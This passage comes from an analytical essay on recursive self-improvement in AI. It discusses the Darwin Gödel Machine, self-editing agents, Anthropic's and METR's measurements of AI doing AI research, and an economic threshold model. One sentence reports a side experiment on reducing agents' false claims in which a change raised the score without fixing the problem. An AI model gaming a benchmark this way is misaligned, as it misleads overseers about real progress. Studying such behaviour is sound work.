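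Another result supports the claim that the agents became better editors. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the difference in scores, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

However, the 38.0% score on Polyglot is probably too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, as in architecture search. When Zhang and colleagues retested the winning agent on the whole benchmark, it scored 30.7%. The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets of tasks (14.0% and 14.2%), so the full set does not seem to be harder.

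The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by only about one point when either of two Claude models replaced the original o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, which fits the SWE-bench result much better than the Polyglot result. Some of the Polyglot agent's changes may have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

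The design assumes that an agent that solves more benchmark tasks is also better at editing itself. Both activities are coding, so the assumption is more plausible than it would be for an image classifier, but agents can inherit any flaw in the benchmark along with the improvements. Zhang and colleagues report an example from a side experiment on reducing the agents' false claims, in which one change raised the score without fixing the underlying problem.

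### Later self-modifying agents

Several related systems change what the loop can edit or how it picks parents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent together with all its descendants. This avoids assuming that good coders make good editors. An agent with a modest score may have excellent descendants, and recursive improvement depends on the descendants. Live-SWE-Agent instead rewrites its tools while working on a task.

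Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the procedure for deciding what to modify. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make that procedure editable too. This removes one fixed part of the loop, but it doesn't guarantee stronger feedback. An agent that can rewrite its own method of improvement can also make it worse, and the loop still needs a reliable test to detect this.

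### What AI laboratories report

The language model is the most important part of a coding agent, and AI companies improve it by training new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how much of that work the company's own models now do. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, which Anthropic says it has not reached. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models they describe.

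Anthropic's Claude models wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the best model quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

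Anthropic also gives each new model the same optimisation test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

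This search loop, much like AlphaEvolve's, has a fixed goal and an automatic score. The improvement in a year is striking, but the absolute figure of 52 means little because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic makes this point and warns against reading the figure as a speedup of real training.

By contrast, six AI models made only small contributions in a METR test with less room for improvement, The Decoder reports. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The models started from a highly optimised version from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $2,500, for each further 1% speedup. At that estimate, which METR calls very uncertain, $10,000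 of human work would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

Both results could easily be true of the same model, because large gains are easy to find in code that nobody has optimised and hard to find in code experts have worked on for years. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and start from the observation that agents have so far taken the low-hanging ones. Frontier training code is closer to the NanoGPT case than to Anthropic's test, although a large laboratory also has a lot of neglected code where an agent can find easy gains.

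Doing research also requires deciding what to try. Anthropic examined 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been a good one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first comparison is useful for tracking progress between models, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers, because it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

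In a longer trial, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, a problem that researchers in architecture search had already run into with small proxy tasks.

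As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. Automated review may ease this bottleneck. Anthropic estimates that a Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Anthropic argues that compounding acceleration will continue even if its models never develop good research judgement, because most progress in AI comes from many small steps that the models can already carry out. The argument is strong for a large first gain but weaker for compounding, which requires that faster researchers produce models that speed them up by a further, comparable amount. Successive Claude models have improved, but they also benefited from more computing power and data, and the published figures don't separate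 these causes from the effect of faster research.

### An estimate of the feedback's strength

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate the strength of this feedback. Their main loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, and from more capable AI to faster discovery of algorithms. They ask whether the loop could keep accelerating if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. With some simplifying assumptions, the condition is

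$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The other two factors are elasticities. One is the percentage change in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%, and the other is the percentage change in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

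Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the first factor is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and put the last factor at about 6.5. Tripling efficiency therefore raises the index by 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 7 points triple research effort in turn, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate from engineers' reported productivity gains that each point has added around 9% since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, 7 points would not quite double research effort, and the product of the three factors is about 0.59.

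They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. The inputs are very uncertain. The table shows the results of the same calculation using other published estimates of algorithmic progress that they list, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point | Product if the actual gain is 9% |
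|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | 0.49 |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.23 |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already be above the threshold. Other uncertainties could mean the loop is weaker than the calculation implies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this has made research effort grow faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less progress than the calculation assumes. The 9% also rests on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may well be too high. In their note for METR, two of the paper's authors described the calibration in an earlier version as very loose and a first draft.

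Below the threshold, growth slows in percentage terms but need not stop at a fixed total, so the threshold differs somewhat from r = 1 in the simpler model. At the threshold, growth is exponential, and above it the growth rate rises.

Crossing the threshold also wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration. Suppose training has two stages that need equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55% of what it was, and no further improvement to it could bring the total below 50%. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that end when the parts AI has not improved begin to dominate.

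They expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes a lot, as in optimising architectures. The long history of proxy tasks that misranked candidate architectures supports this.

An acceleration might also remain narrow, with AI systems becoming much better at optimising algorithms without improving equally at other work. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly lead to systems that are superhuman at everything. In Reed's view, a system can get good at solving problems only through contact with them, which requires slow and expensive use in the real world. The argument is weakest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate problems and check the answers.

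Another, slower loop is financial. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This could sustain progress when better algorithms alone would not, and it doesn't require any automation of research.

### Extrapolating from architecture search

The best reason to extrapolate from architecture search is that newer systems still propose changes, test them and keep what scores well. Architecture search also has a long record with controlled comparisons, which the laboratories' own reports lack. In that record, people's choices before the search accounted for much of the gain, and scores from low-compute tests were often poor guides for the search. Discoveries such as Primer and Lion also looked less impressive in later tests or at larger scale. Using a language model does not remove these problems. Even a system that proposes better changes has to wait for experiments,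 and each improvement is still harder to find than the last. On this view, AI research by AI should bring large gains at first, then smaller ones as the easy improvements run out.

The best reason not to extrapolate from the older searches is that they had no way to improve themselves. AmoebaNet-A could not have proposed its successor, however accurate it became, so r was zero by construction. The weak feedback in those loops is therefore not evidence of how strong it would be in a loop where each new model does the proposing. The NASNet space also limited a search to forty choices, while a coding agent can change the training data, the optimiser, the test or its own tools. Regularised evolution had no part that a better model could replace, whereas AlphaEvolve's results improved when its developers gave it a stronger model.

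The second argument is right that data on regularised evolution cannot show how large r is. The first is right that r is limited by diminishing returns and the resources needed for evaluation, which affect any loop that learns from experiments. The best small-scale evidence on the size of r comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a fixed editor achieved about 60% of the gain.

A laboratory could run a similar comparison by giving some research teams the newest model and others an older one, giving every team the same computing budget, and measuring how much each group improves the next model. The data Cunningham and colleagues would most like to see include a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity.
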